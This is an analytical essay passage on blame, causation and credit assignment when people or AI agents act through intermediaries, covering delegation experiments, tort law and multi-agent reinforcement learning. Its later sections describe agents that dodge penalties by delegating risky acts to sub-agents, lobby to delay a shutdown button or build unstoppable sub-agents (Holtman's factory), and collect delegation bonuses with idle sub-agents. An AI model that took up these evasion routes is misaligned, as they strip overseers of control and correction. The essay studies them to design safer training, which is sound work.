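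Acting through others can protect a planner's reputation. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues described a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version the company raised the price itself, and in another it sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price even more. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it sold the drug. When people compared the two versions, this difference disappeared.

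Leaving a harmful choice to an intermediary can save a person money. In Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), one player could choose a fair or an unfair division of money among four people, or leave the choice to a second player. Those who lost out could pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the second player chose the unfair division, most of the punishment fell on that player, although the first could have guaranteed a fair division. Avoiding punishment gave the first player a strong reason to delegate.

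### Cheating through a machine

The same temptation exists with AI. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could make money by cheating, such as reporting a die roll. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine by writing its rules, choosing its training data or setting how far it should put profit ahead of honesty.

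According to Scientific American, about 5% of participants were dishonest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with 88% when they set a goal for the machine. The preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating also rose when people could choose training data, and that these effects appeared whether or not people could decline to delegate.

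Setting a goal lets a person benefit from a lie without typing one. Henry did something similar when he asked for money and left the method to the AI, and other people judged him fairly leniently. The two sets of experiments used different people and tasks, so they do not prove that anyone delegates to get that leniency. But they add to the worry that Yao's rule could reward vague instructions, since the rule would favour the form of delegation in which people cheated most.

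Whether a dishonest request leads to harm also depends on whether the intermediary refuses it. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had participants give written instructions to either large language models or human agents. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a specific prohibition reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A developer can therefore affect how much cheating happens even when the idea comes from the user.

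### Whether courts already follow ordinary judgement

Lawyers have long argued about how judges decide what counts as the proximate cause of a harm. Formalists hold that a judge first identifies the cause, as a matter of fact, and then decides who is responsible. Legal realists such as Leon Green thought that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause.

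In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Knobe and Shapiro (2021) propose that people first judge whether an act was abnormal, meaning either unusual or wrong. This judgment affects whether they see the act as the cause of the harm, which then helps them decide who should be liable. The reasoning isn't circular, because thinking that someone acted wrongly is different from thinking that they should pay for a particular harm.

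One of the experiments behind this theory concerns a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. There would have been no problem if either of them had left a pen, but participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

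If courts reason this way, a later act should displace an earlier one as the proximate cause only when the later act is more abnormal. Knobe and Shapiro tested this on cases from *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a leading American textbook. They chose it partly because its authors took the realist view, which made it harder to pick only cases that fit the hypothesis.

In *Henningsen v Markowitz* (1928), a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old. The boy's mother hid it, but he found it six months later, and a shot blinded a younger boy in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, the mother was careless, but hiding the rifle badly was no more abnormal than selling it to a child. Their theory also explains why a doctor's ordinary carelessness usually doesn't relieve the person who injured the patient of responsibility, while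 an extreme blunder can. In *Purchase v Seelye* (1918), a surgeon mistook a railway worker for another patient and operated on the wrong side of his body, and the court did not hold the railway responsible for the surgeon's mistake.

Knobe and Shapiro can explain this pair of results by saying that gross negligence is worse than ordinary negligence. Hart and Honoré found the results harder to explain. They had to say that ordinary negligence is not voluntary in their sense, and that gross negligence breaks the causal chain because it is so abnormal.

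A weakness of the theory is that nobody measured how abnormal the acts in these cases seemed. Knobe and Shapiro judged that themselves, knowing how each case had ended. Some courts have let the seller off when parents knew about a dangerous object and failed to hide it properly, and the theory can accommodate this if those parents' carelessness is judged more abnormal. A better test would have people rate the acts without knowing the verdicts, then check whether the ratings predict the verdicts.

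Knobe and Shapiro also allow exceptions for policy reasons. One is New York's limit on liability for spreading fires, which Andrews defended in *Palsgraf*. Another covers coincidences, where a defendant's carelessness puts someone in the place where they are injured but doesn't make the injury more likely. They say courts are usually open about making such exceptions, which helps keep the theory from fitting every possible result.

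On their account, the company's carelessness in giving the sub-agent delete rights would probably still count as the cause in the storage case, since deleting old files is a fairly ordinary way to save money. If the sub-agent had broken through a block to reach customers' folders, there would be a stronger case for treating it as the cause, although it could not pay compensation.

### Whether the law should listen

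Even if courts do follow ordinary judgement, they might be wrong to. Moore thinks courts make an understandable mistake when they let a defendant's culpability affect their findings on causation. A court has already considered how badly the defendant behaved when deciding whether there was a breach of duty, so it need not count that again. He adds that the wrongness of an act cannot help to cause an earthquake or a train crash.

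Knobe and Shapiro answer that the wrongness of an act doesn't change whether it contributed to a harm. Any harm has countless contributing causes, and wrongness only affects which of them people select as *the* cause. This answers the objection about the train crash but not the one about double counting. The second objection requires their further argument that we can use normality to work out which dangers a reasonable person would consider. A driver should allow for the car in front braking suddenly, because people make mistakes, but need not bulletproof her car in case a gang opens fire. On this view, ordinary causal judgement is useful to the law because it reflects a fair limit on how much we must do to protect others from wrongdoers.

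Felipe Jiménez objects in *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* that the public's understanding is the wrong place to look for the meaning of a legal concept, because law is an artificial and technical system. This is a good reason not to change legal rules because of an online survey. The objection is weaker once a judge has asked a jury to decide, since the jurors' understanding then affects the verdict whatever specialists think.

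People can also misjudge who caused a harm because they are influenced by irrelevant facts. The Psychologist describes a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke about a driver who has an accident while speeding home. People were more likely to blame him for causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present, although what he was hiding had nothing to do with how he drove. Knobe and Shapiro accept that a wish to blame someone sometimes shapes judgements of cause, but they think it does not explain the main pattern. Lagnado and Channon found that their results fitted Alicke's theory of blame better than the main competing theory.

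Rather than accept or reject people's judgements as a whole, it is better to ask whether each effect has a reason behind it that someone could defend in open court. People blame a user more for ordering a hack than for asking for money, and rightly so, because the user who orders a hack intends the crime. They may also be right to blame an AI less than a person for the same act if the AI cannot understand or respond to moral reasons. But that inability doesn't justify rating the AI's instruction as less of a *cause* than a person's when the same words led to the same hack.

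The effect of splitting the AI is the hardest to defend. Henry made the same request and knew the same amount about the consequences whether the AI had one part or two. If courts used his lower rating as a guide to liability, responsibility would depend on how an engineer designed the software or how a lawyer described it.

Paharia's experiment suggests a way to reduce this bias, because people no longer judged indirect harm more leniently when they compared it with direct harm. The clinic's lawyer could ask jurors whether they would judge the engineer differently if one agent had done the whole job, and a judge could tell them that the number of agents does not matter in itself. It is unclear whether this would work, since Carro and Lagnado's participants read a few paragraphs alone, with the facts already settled, whereas jurors hear days of conflicting evidence and then must persuade one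 another.

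## Rewarding and penalising a model for what its sub-agents do

A jury decides who is responsible for a past loss, whereas a developer who trains an agent on a similar loss wants to change what the agent does in thousands of later jobs. The developer has to decide how much to penalise the parent's vague instruction and how much to penalise the sub-agent's deletion. Computer scientists call this a credit assignment problem. Some of the methods they use for it closely resemble legal tests of causation, although they usually use them to make teams of agents better at mathematics or research.

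### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called a reward, and one attempt, from the first instruction to the final score, is called an episode.

"More likely" has an exact meaning for a language model. The model writes text in short pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

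The basic way to adjust the weights is the policy gradient. In its simplest form, the update for one action is:

θ ← θ + η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here *a* is what the model did, *s* is everything it had read at that point, and π(a | s) is the probability it gave to *a*. The weights are θ, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. R is the episode's reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward for similar attempts, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes *a* more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The software adds up these changes for everything the model did in the episode.

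Suppose the parent writes a vague instruction 60% of the time and a clear one otherwise, and a single weight controls the choice through a standard logistic curve. The vague instruction leads to a reward of −4. With a baseline of 0 and a step size of 0.1, one update lowers the probability of the vague instruction from 60% to about 56%.

Suppose the sub-agent would have deleted the scans whatever the parent wrote, so the parent receives −4 after either instruction. Training makes the vague instruction less likely after the 60% of episodes in which the parent writes it, and the clear one less likely after the other 40%. On average, these changes cancel exactly. Over enough episodes, an instruction becomes less likely only if it leads to worse results than the alternatives the parent might have written. The policy gradient therefore works rather like a but-for test on averages, even though the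 penalty in any one episode may have nothing to do with what the parent did.

### No intervening acts, but a deadline

The formula has no term for who acted between the parent's instruction and the loss, so it has no counterpart to Hart and Honoré's rule about free, deliberate and informed acts. The update for the parent's instruction uses the full −4 even if the sub-agent opened the files, recognised them as medical images and deleted them on purpose. The same is true if the sub-agent disobeyed an explicit order or a person made the last decision.

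The formula has no foreseeability rule either, so a freak accident counts in full in the episode where it happens. Averaged over many episodes, its weight is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, the same product that appears in Learned Hand's test for negligence.

Whether a harm affects the reward depends on when the episode ends and what the scorer measures. Suppose the episode ends when the agent reports a lower bill. In the buggy script variant, the script runs that night, after scoring, so the agent gets a good score and training makes it *more* likely to schedule untested scripts. Losses that the trained model causes months later, or that the published script causes at another clinic, don't count either. In the sub-agent variant, the scans disappear during the episode, but this affects the reward only if the scorer checks for the scans as well as the bill. In *Reinforcement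 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of training methods for teams of agents, Zhang (2026) makes the general point that no method can assign credit for something the reward does not measure.

An agent trained under these conditions could learn to prefer intermediaries that act late, even if no one intended it. The developer can reduce the problem by running the simulated clock forward before scoring, so that the nightly script runs and any deletions happen before the score is assigned. It is fairly easy to simulate one night, harder to simulate months of new files, and harder still to simulate everyone who might download a script.

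Many training set-ups also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty that comes 100 steps after an instruction counts for about 37% of its full size in the update for that instruction. This resembles the idea that causes weaken along a chain of events, but the discount depends only on the number of steps, so ten routine hand-offs reduce the penalty as much as ten unlikely coincidences.

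### One score, frozen sub-agents or separate credit

The simplest way to train a parent with its sub-agents is to give them all the same reward. If the parent wrote a careful instruction and the sub-agent ignored it, both get the same penalty. An agent that contributed nothing also shares the reward for a success, a problem engineers call free-riding. These errors cancel over enough episodes, but agents' episodes are long and expensive. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a set-up in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If every token gets the same penalty, one bad command near the start is penalised no more than the sensible ones after it, and training needs a great many episodes to distinguish them.

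Another choice is to freeze the sub-agents and train only the parent. The sub-agents are then part of the parent's environment, like the file system, and the parent has to learn which instructions work with them. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It trains a model to write a plan that sets each worker's duty, its level of computing power and which other workers' results it sees. Other models carry out the plan, but training updates only the planner. To find out which part of the plan mattered, the software changes one item, for example by replacing a worker's specific duty with a generic one, and runs the plan again. It then applies the difference in reward only to the words that specified that item.

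Training only the parent is a bit like vicarious liability, because the parent bears the whole penalty for its sub-agents' mistakes. But unlike an employer, it can't retrain them. If the sub-agents never learn to check before deleting anything, the parent's instructions have to guard against every mistake the sub-agents might make, and those instructions may work less well with their next version.

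Developers can also reward delegation itself. Zhang's survey of agent teams describes how Moonshot trained the parent in its Kimi K2.5 system, which could start up to 100 sub-agents. Besides a reward for doing the task well, the parent got one bonus when parallel work actually saved time and another when sub-agents finished. Without safeguards, such a parent may start sub-agents that do nothing useful just to collect the bonus. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on.

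The remaining option is to credit each agent for its own contribution. That requires estimating what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which an ordinary episode doesn't show.

### When the parent and sub-agent share weights

The parent and its sub-agents are often the same model with different instructions. A method called SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner and its workers this way. Every penalty then changes the same weights, whichever agent's text it was for. How the penalty is divided therefore determines whether the model learns to change how it writes instructions or how it decides whether to delete a file, rather than which model is penalised. A model penalised for deleting unfamiliar files as a sub-agent may also become more careful about them when it writes instructions.

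Freezing the sub-agents is also harder when they share the parent's weights, because training only on the parent's text still changes how the sub-agents behave unless they run on an older copy of the model.

The splitting problem that affects Shapley values remains even when the planner and its workers share weights. SHARP's training objective averages over the planner and all its workers in each episode. The planner's text therefore counts for half of the average when there is one worker and a tenth when there are nine, so a planner can reduce the penalty for its own bad instructions by starting more workers.

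### Charging two agents for one loss

Suppose the developer gives +1 for cutting the bill and −5 for losing files that someone needs. The actual run scores −4. It would have scored +1 if the parent had written a clear instruction, if the sub-agent had asked before deleting, or both.

A *difference reward* is the actual score minus the score with one agent's act replaced. It is −4 − 1 = −5 for the parent and also −5 for the sub-agent. The two rewards add up to −10, although the score fell by only 5 points. The Shapley value averages each agent's effect on the score over the orders in which the two careless acts could be added, which gives each agent −2.5.

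The Shapley value is clearly better for dividing compensation, since nobody should pay the clinic twice, but for training, counting the harm twice is often right. If each precaution also took time that the developer valued at 3 points, one precaution would still be worthwhile, because it would raise the score from −4 to −2. The difference reward would therefore give each careless act −2. The Shapley value would give each +0.5, because its calculation also includes the case where both agents take precautions and waste 3 points. A model trained on those credits would learn to leave the scans unprotected.

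Penalising both agents for the same loss does not necessarily make both take the precaution forever. Once one agent reliably takes it, the other's carelessness no longer changes the result, so the careless agent's difference reward for the loss falls to zero.

Like the but-for test, difference rewards fail when two sub-agents delete the scans at the same time, because neither is penalised. The randomness of language models helps, since one sub-agent will sometimes delete the scans when the other does not, and its deletion is then decisive. If each holds back in one episode out of ten, a deletion receives an average penalty of 0.5 points. This is a weak signal for a loss of 5 points, and it weakens further as the sub-agents become more consistent.

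| Situation | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either precaution would have saved the scans | −5 each | −2.5 each |
| The same, but each precaution costs 3 points | −2 each | +0.5 each |
| Two sub-agents both delete the scans | 0 each | −2.5 each |

### Removing an agent

To calculate a difference reward, a developer has to choose what to put in place of the agent's act. One option is to put nothing there. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this, called CCPO, and tests it on pairs of models that solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The software also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's help, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two scores. This doesn't work for the Solver, because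 without a Solver there is no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines its scores with and without help, giving more weight to the score with help if the Thinker has been useful in the past.

The Solver's score without help does not depend on anything the Thinker wrote. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting such a score leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, for the same reason that penalties for an irrelevant instruction cancel out. The subtraction can therefore make training less noisy without biasing it, though their software later adjusts the credit in ways that complicate this.

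The method requires generating and checking an extra answer for every attempt. The gains over a shared reward were modest. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for each of four models. On the much smaller AMC23 set, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

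SHARP assigns credit by removal in a system where a planner uses workers to search the web and run code. The software hides one worker's contribution and gives that worker +1 if the planner's answer changes from right to wrong, or −1 if it changes from wrong to right. This is a difference reward rather than the Shapley value that the method's name refers to, because it tests only one removal per worker and doesn't average over different groups of agents. Each agent also gets a shared reward for a correct answer and a small reward for using tools properly.

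The planner's separate credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner is therefore rewarded for its workers' successes but penalised for the damage they do only through the shared reward. This is the reverse of vicarious liability, and it would be a poor rule for the storage case, where the developer wants to correct the parent's vague instruction.

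SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method. Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the finished system used about 9% fewer tokens per question. The share of "harmful" workers, meaning only those that spoiled an answer, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

One of the paper's examples shows how much this depends on the scoring. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist, which is correct about the parties. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents the worker as harmful, presumably because that answer matched the answer key. The method correctly traced the low score to the worker, but this meant penalising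 the worker for an accurate report.

### Replacing one message and replaying the rest

Removing the parent's message shows whether it was better than no message, but a developer usually wants to know whether the parent could have written a better one. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this with software called C3. It returns to the moment before a message, has the model write several alternatives, continues the run from each one several times, and compares the average scores.

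Suppose C3 tries four instructions in the storage case and continues from each one four times. With "free up what we can do without", the scans disappear in three of the four continuations, and the average score is −2.75. With "check who owns each folder first", they never disappear, and the average score is +1. The other two instructions average −0.25 and −1.5. Each instruction's credit is its own average minus the average of the other three, so the vague instruction gets −2.5 and the instruction to check gets +2.5.

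Removal adds the same amount to the credit of every message the parent might write at a given point, so it doesn't change which message gets the most credit. But the amount varies between points, which makes credits at different points hard to compare. When Chen and colleagues removed the opening message at 150 points, the score was about 0.16 above or below the average with a message, on a scale from 0 to 1.

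They call C3's credit exact, meaning that it is right on average and that more replays bring it closer to the true value. This holds only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the software can draw the missing parts from the right probabilities. A conversation between two models about algebra easily meets this condition, but a storage agent's work does not, because replaying its messages can't restore deleted files. The software would need a copy of the account, as would an investigator replaying the loss. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that if something important is missing from the record, the text and scores may not show even whether an act helped or hurt.

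C3 outperformed training methods that assign credit less specifically. Over five training runs, two-agent teams trained with C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for teams trained on one shared score per run and 69.3% for teams trained with a second model that predicted the outcome. But the models could write only 512 tokens per message. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048, the untrained model scored 88.5% and C3 raised that to 89.5%, so part of the gain under the 512-token limit may have come from learning to be brief.

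With the longer limit, C3 also used 120 million training tokens, 37% fewer than the predictive method, because replay regenerates only what comes after the message in question.

Messages are harder to rank consistently in long chains. To test C3's consistency, the researchers split the replays into two halves and compared the rankings. The correlation for the opening message was 0.64 in a two-agent chain but 0.01, close to random, in a ten-agent chain, mainly because the opening message in the long chain made very little difference to the final answer.

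These tests of CCPO, SHARP and C3 measured whether teams got the right answer, not whether they harmed anyone. Harm would be harder to learn from because it is rarer. If an instruction leads to a lost archive once in a thousand runs, there is about a 1.6% chance that sixteen replays will include a loss. A developer would need many more replays, or test cases where the harm is more likely than in real work.

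### Credit without blame

Either blame or a training penalty can be appropriate without the other. Unavoidable ignorance excuses a person from blame, but it is no reason to withhold a penalty in training, because the penalty may teach the model to find out. The penalty is meant only to change what the model does next, so the model doesn't have to understand what it did wrong or be capable of deserving anything.

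Conversely, a blameworthy act may need no penalty. If a developer has already replaced the model that did it, updating the old model's weights achieves nothing. But people often think a wrongdoer still deserves blame even when there is no chance of a repeat.

Ordinary policy-gradient updates and C3 also treat luck differently. Suppose the parent writes the same vague instruction twice, and the sub-agent opens a customer's folder in only one of the runs. An ordinary policy-gradient update penalises the instruction in that run and rewards it in the other. Many people would say that the parent was equally careless both times. C3 comes closer to that judgement because it averages over several continuations and penalises the instruction for the risk it created, whether or not the original run ended badly.

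### Whether exact credit is always best

Less noisy credit lets a developer learn more from each episode, but causally exact credit has no single definition. Zhang argues in the survey of credit assignment that the causal effect of an act depends on what one compares it with, how the other agents behave afterwards, how long one waits and how one scores the result. CCPO compares a message with silence, *COLLATOR* compares a specific duty with a generic one, and C3 compares a message with others the same model would write, so all three could be accurate and still give different numbers.

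C3's comparison would give a consistently careless model almost no signal to change, which matters for safety. If the parent nearly always writes vague instructions, all four alternatives will probably be vague. They will lose the scans about equally often, so each will get a credit near zero. To correct this, the developer would have to add a clear instruction to the comparison, or first teach the model by example to write one. Accounts of causation that rank causes by how unusual they are have the same problem.

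Exact credit also depends on the other agents in the team. If the sub-agent always checks who owns a folder, the parent's vague wording does no harm in training, so the correct causal credit for that wording is zero. The developer may later pair the same parent with a cheaper sub-agent that doesn't check. Engineers often want two independent safeguards for this reason, but a training signal that rewards only what made a difference gives the model no reason to keep the second one. If the second safeguard takes any time, training will tend to remove it.

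The effort of scoring matters too. Zhang's survey of agent teams suggests that developers who use more detailed rewards can get by with less detailed credit assignment. The scorer can deduct a point whenever an agent deletes files without checking who owns them, rather than replay a run many times to find out whether a missing check led to the loss. The deduction is a crude measure of causation, since most unchecked deletions do no damage. But it works on the first episode, it doesn't require anyone to recreate a clinic's archive, and it keeps both the parent and the sub-agent careful even when care by either one would have prevented the loss.

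## Penalties and rules that stop at the model's own acts

A rule that deducts a point for every unchecked deletion has to specify whose deletions count. If it counts only the model's own because those are easy to find in its log, a model that can start sub-agents could avoid the deduction by getting one of them to delete the files.

Suppose a model can earn 1 point by doing a task quickly, with a 30% chance of a harm that the developer penalizes by 10 points, or 0.5 points by doing it slowly and safely. If the model does the task quickly itself, its expected score is 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2, so it would do better to use the safe method, or even to refuse and score 0. If it hands the quick version to a sub-agent, and the penalty covers only the model's own acts, its expected score is 1, which is higher than for any of the other options.

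| Option | Penalty covers only the model's own acts | Penalty also covers its sub-agents' acts |
|---|---|---|
| Do the risky task directly | −2 | −2 |
| Have a sub-agent do it | 1 | −2 |
| Use the safe method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Under the narrow penalty, training favours delegation, and the chance of harm is still 30%, the same as with no penalty. Training favours the safe method only when the penalty passes through to the parent.

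The penalty doesn't have to pass through to the parent in full. If the parent bears a fraction *f* of it, delegating is worth 1 − 3*f*, which is less than 0.5 once *f* is more than a sixth. Splitting the penalty equally between a parent and one sub-agent would be enough. With nine sub-agents, an equal split would not be enough, because the parent would bear only a tenth of the penalty and delegating would be worth 0.7. Delegating would also be worth 0.7 if the parent bore the whole penalty but the developer traced only one harm in ten back to it.

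This problem arises when the score leaves out harm done by others. The policy gradient is not the cause, since it applies the score to everything the model did, regardless of who acted last.

If the developer trained the sub-agent under the same rule, it would be penalized for acting directly, but whether it refused would depend on the information it had. If the parent's instructions leave out that some folders belong to customers, the sub-agent might estimate the risk at 3%. Its expected score would then be 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.7, so it would go ahead. A narrow penalty can therefore reward a parent for giving its sub-agents less information, even if the parent never plans to deceive them. It can also reward writing a script, which cannot refuse.

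### Penalties on an agent's own power

Researchers found a similar flaw in impact penalties, which discourage an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. These penalties are attractive because nobody has to list every possible harm in advance. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in their review, *Low-impact agency*, that the developer does have to choose a baseline, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, and a way to measure departures from it.

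One method, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in what the agent itself *could* do. The developer picks some test goals and compares how well the agent could achieve them after an action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. With a single test goal, the penalty is:

|ability after acting − ability after doing nothing| / ability after doing nothing

Suppose the test goal is to put a marker file in as many folders as possible, and the storage agent can reach 10 folders. The company offers the agent administrator access once, which would let it reach 40. If the agent accepts, the penalty is (40 − 10)/10 = 3. If it instead passes the access to a sub-agent that only works to cut bills and takes no further orders, the agent itself can still mark only 10 folders. The penalty is then 0, even though the sub-agent is now working in the company's files with administrator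 access.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the general version of this argument. A penalty for increasing an agent's own abilities does not cover the abilities of a sub-agent it creates, unless the agent controls the sub-agent once it starts to act, in which case the sub-agent's abilities count as the agent's own. The penalty therefore gives the agent a perverse incentive to create a powerful sub-agent that it cannot direct. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could get around the penalty in the same way by persuading a person to act for it.

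Penalties for *reducing* the agent's abilities are harder to avoid by creating a sub-agent, because a sub-agent that obstructed the agent would trigger them. However, a powerful agent can do a great deal of damage without losing any of its own abilities.

A more direct solution is to measure the world instead of the agent. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed tracking billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising departures from the values they would otherwise have had. The penalty is the same whether a parent, a sub-agent or a script caused the change. In the storage case, the number of files that customers can still open would fall no matter which of them deleted the scans.

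Someone still has to decide which changes matter. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI system's actions slightly disturb the Earth's motion, which over a billion years shifts the orbits of the planets. That is a far bigger impact than killing everyone on Earth if impact is measured by the mass displaced. Similarly, a penalty based on terabytes lost would be higher for losing a large folder of rubbish than for losing a few irreplaceable scans.

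### A factory that builds an unstoppable sub-agent

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that must decide whether to keep control of its sub-agent. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people change its goals or shut it down. Holtman's agent runs a car factory and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars at each step. An electric car always earns it 1 point. A petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards.

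If the agent doesn't interfere, the people press the button after six steps. But the agent can build one fewer car and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. It does this because each step of delay lets it keep earning 2 points per petrol car.

Holtman removes this incentive by compensating the agent when people press the button. The compensation equals the score the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the score it can expect now. The timing of the press then doesn't affect the agent's total score, so the agent stops lobbying. As a side effect, the agent plans before the press roughly as if nobody will ever press the button, though Holtman warns that this doesn't hold in every case.

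Suppose the agent can pause production to build a second line, run by a sub-agent that makes only petrol cars. With the same resources, it can build a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it. After the press, a line that ignores the signal would lose 20 points per step, twice what the main agent could earn from electric cars.

The original agent takes these losses into account and builds the stoppable version, though it also lobbies. The compensated agent plans for a future where it never needs to send the signal, so it doesn't care which version it builds. The correction that made this agent easy to stop has also removed its reason to build a stoppable sub-agent.

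Holtman tries two remedies. The first subtracts 10,000 points in any situation where an agent with the post-press goals could not score at least 5. An unstoppable petrol line creates such a situation, so the agent builds the stoppable one. The second gives only 90% of the compensation, so the agent still has some reason to consider what happens after the press. With this remedy, the agent avoids the unstoppable line but still lobbies a little.

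Even the better remedy fails if the sub-agent makes only petrol engines rather than whole cars. The post-press score counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine line carries no penalty and the agent has no reason to make it stoppable. Many intermediaries likewise make something that is harmless until someone else uses it. The published script in the storage case does no damage until a stranger runs it, and the agent that posted it can't recall the copies.

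The developer could penalise the agent for any sub-agent it created and cannot stop, but would have to define "created" and "stop" without leaving loopholes. Holtman imagines an agent that founds and subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. When people press the button, the agent should presumably end the subsidy, but it is less clear whether the agent may disband the club or prevent members from starting another with their own money.

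Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually prefer sub-agents they can stop and redirect, since they can't be sure what they will need later. This is plausible for an agent with a long-term goal, but less so for one that scores well by finishing a single task. A penalty on the agent's own power would encourage it to prefer sub-agents it can't stop or redirect.

### Removing the reason to use a route

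All these remedies try to make the penalty reach further. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do the opposite. They choose a part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its goal, and give the agent no credit for anything it achieves through that part. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a developer to decide which beliefs an AI system should encourage.

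In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the developer calculates the agent's score as if the person had stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path, so it still responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them.

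A developer could treat a sub-agent's actions in the same way and score the parent as if the sub-agent had done nothing. In the example at the start of this section, delegating the risky task would then be worth 0 instead of 1, so the safe method would score higher even if the developer never penalized the harm.

Delegation is often useful, but under this method a parent gets no credit for what its sub-agents achieve, so it has no reason to start them. It also has no reason to write them careful instructions, because the calculation leaves out the harm those instructions would prevent. The method therefore seems better suited to routes that an agent should never exploit, such as persuading the engineer to approve a deletion or changing a monitor's settings.

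Path-specific training also does nothing about accidents. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in the topics they saw. The system was rewarded for clicks, which created an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the drift in tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But tastes also drifted when the recommendations were random.

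A clinic's archive is not stable in this sense. The agent that wrote the buggy script gained nothing from losing the scans, so removing an incentive would not have prevented the loss.

Another difficulty is that the developer has to know what would have happened along the forbidden route by default. Experiments alone generally cannot establish this when effects unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a good simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two rougher substitutes: estimating how the delicate part normally changes, or pretending it doesn't change.

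### Whether a sub-agent is a third party

Developers also guide their models with written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through "the free actions of a third party". For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in.

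The constitution's distinction between direct and indirect harm is close to the legal rule on intervening acts, and it is reasonable when the third party is a person. If it also covered sub-agents, it would recreate the flaw in the narrow penalty. The constitution doesn't specify how much less indirect harm counts, but a model that gave it a tenth of the weight of direct harm would assign delegating the risky task a value of 0.7, higher than the value of the safe method.

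The constitution does not state whether a sub-agent counts as a third party. Several passages suggest that it does not:

- In deciding how much weight to give a harm, Claude should consider whether it was the proximate cause. The contrasting example is giving assistance "to a human who did harm".
- A Claude model that directs Claude sub-agents is "acting as an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents". Operators are the companies and individuals who build products on Claude, and they accept responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms.
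- Claude's uninstructed behaviour must generally meet a higher standard than behaviour someone requested. The engineer asked for a lower bill, not for a sub-agent with the power to delete files.

The passage about operators is the most useful, because it gives the parent a role that carries responsibility when a human holds it. But the passage is meant to settle whose instructions a model should follow, and it does not make the parent answerable for what its sub-agents do. It also covers only sub-agents that are Claude models. Askell and colleagues add that whatever a sub-agent sends back is information to evaluate rather than an instruction. A parent that followed this would evaluate a report of "freed 40 terabytes" before accepting it.

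Scripts are easier to classify, because the constitution lists code among the things Claude produces and should not make harmful. The published script is a harder case because the stranger who ran it is a human third party but, unlike the lockpicking student who became a burglar, never chose to do harm. The constitution recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. An agent could likewise imagine 1,000 strangers downloading its script, some of whom will not read the instructions.

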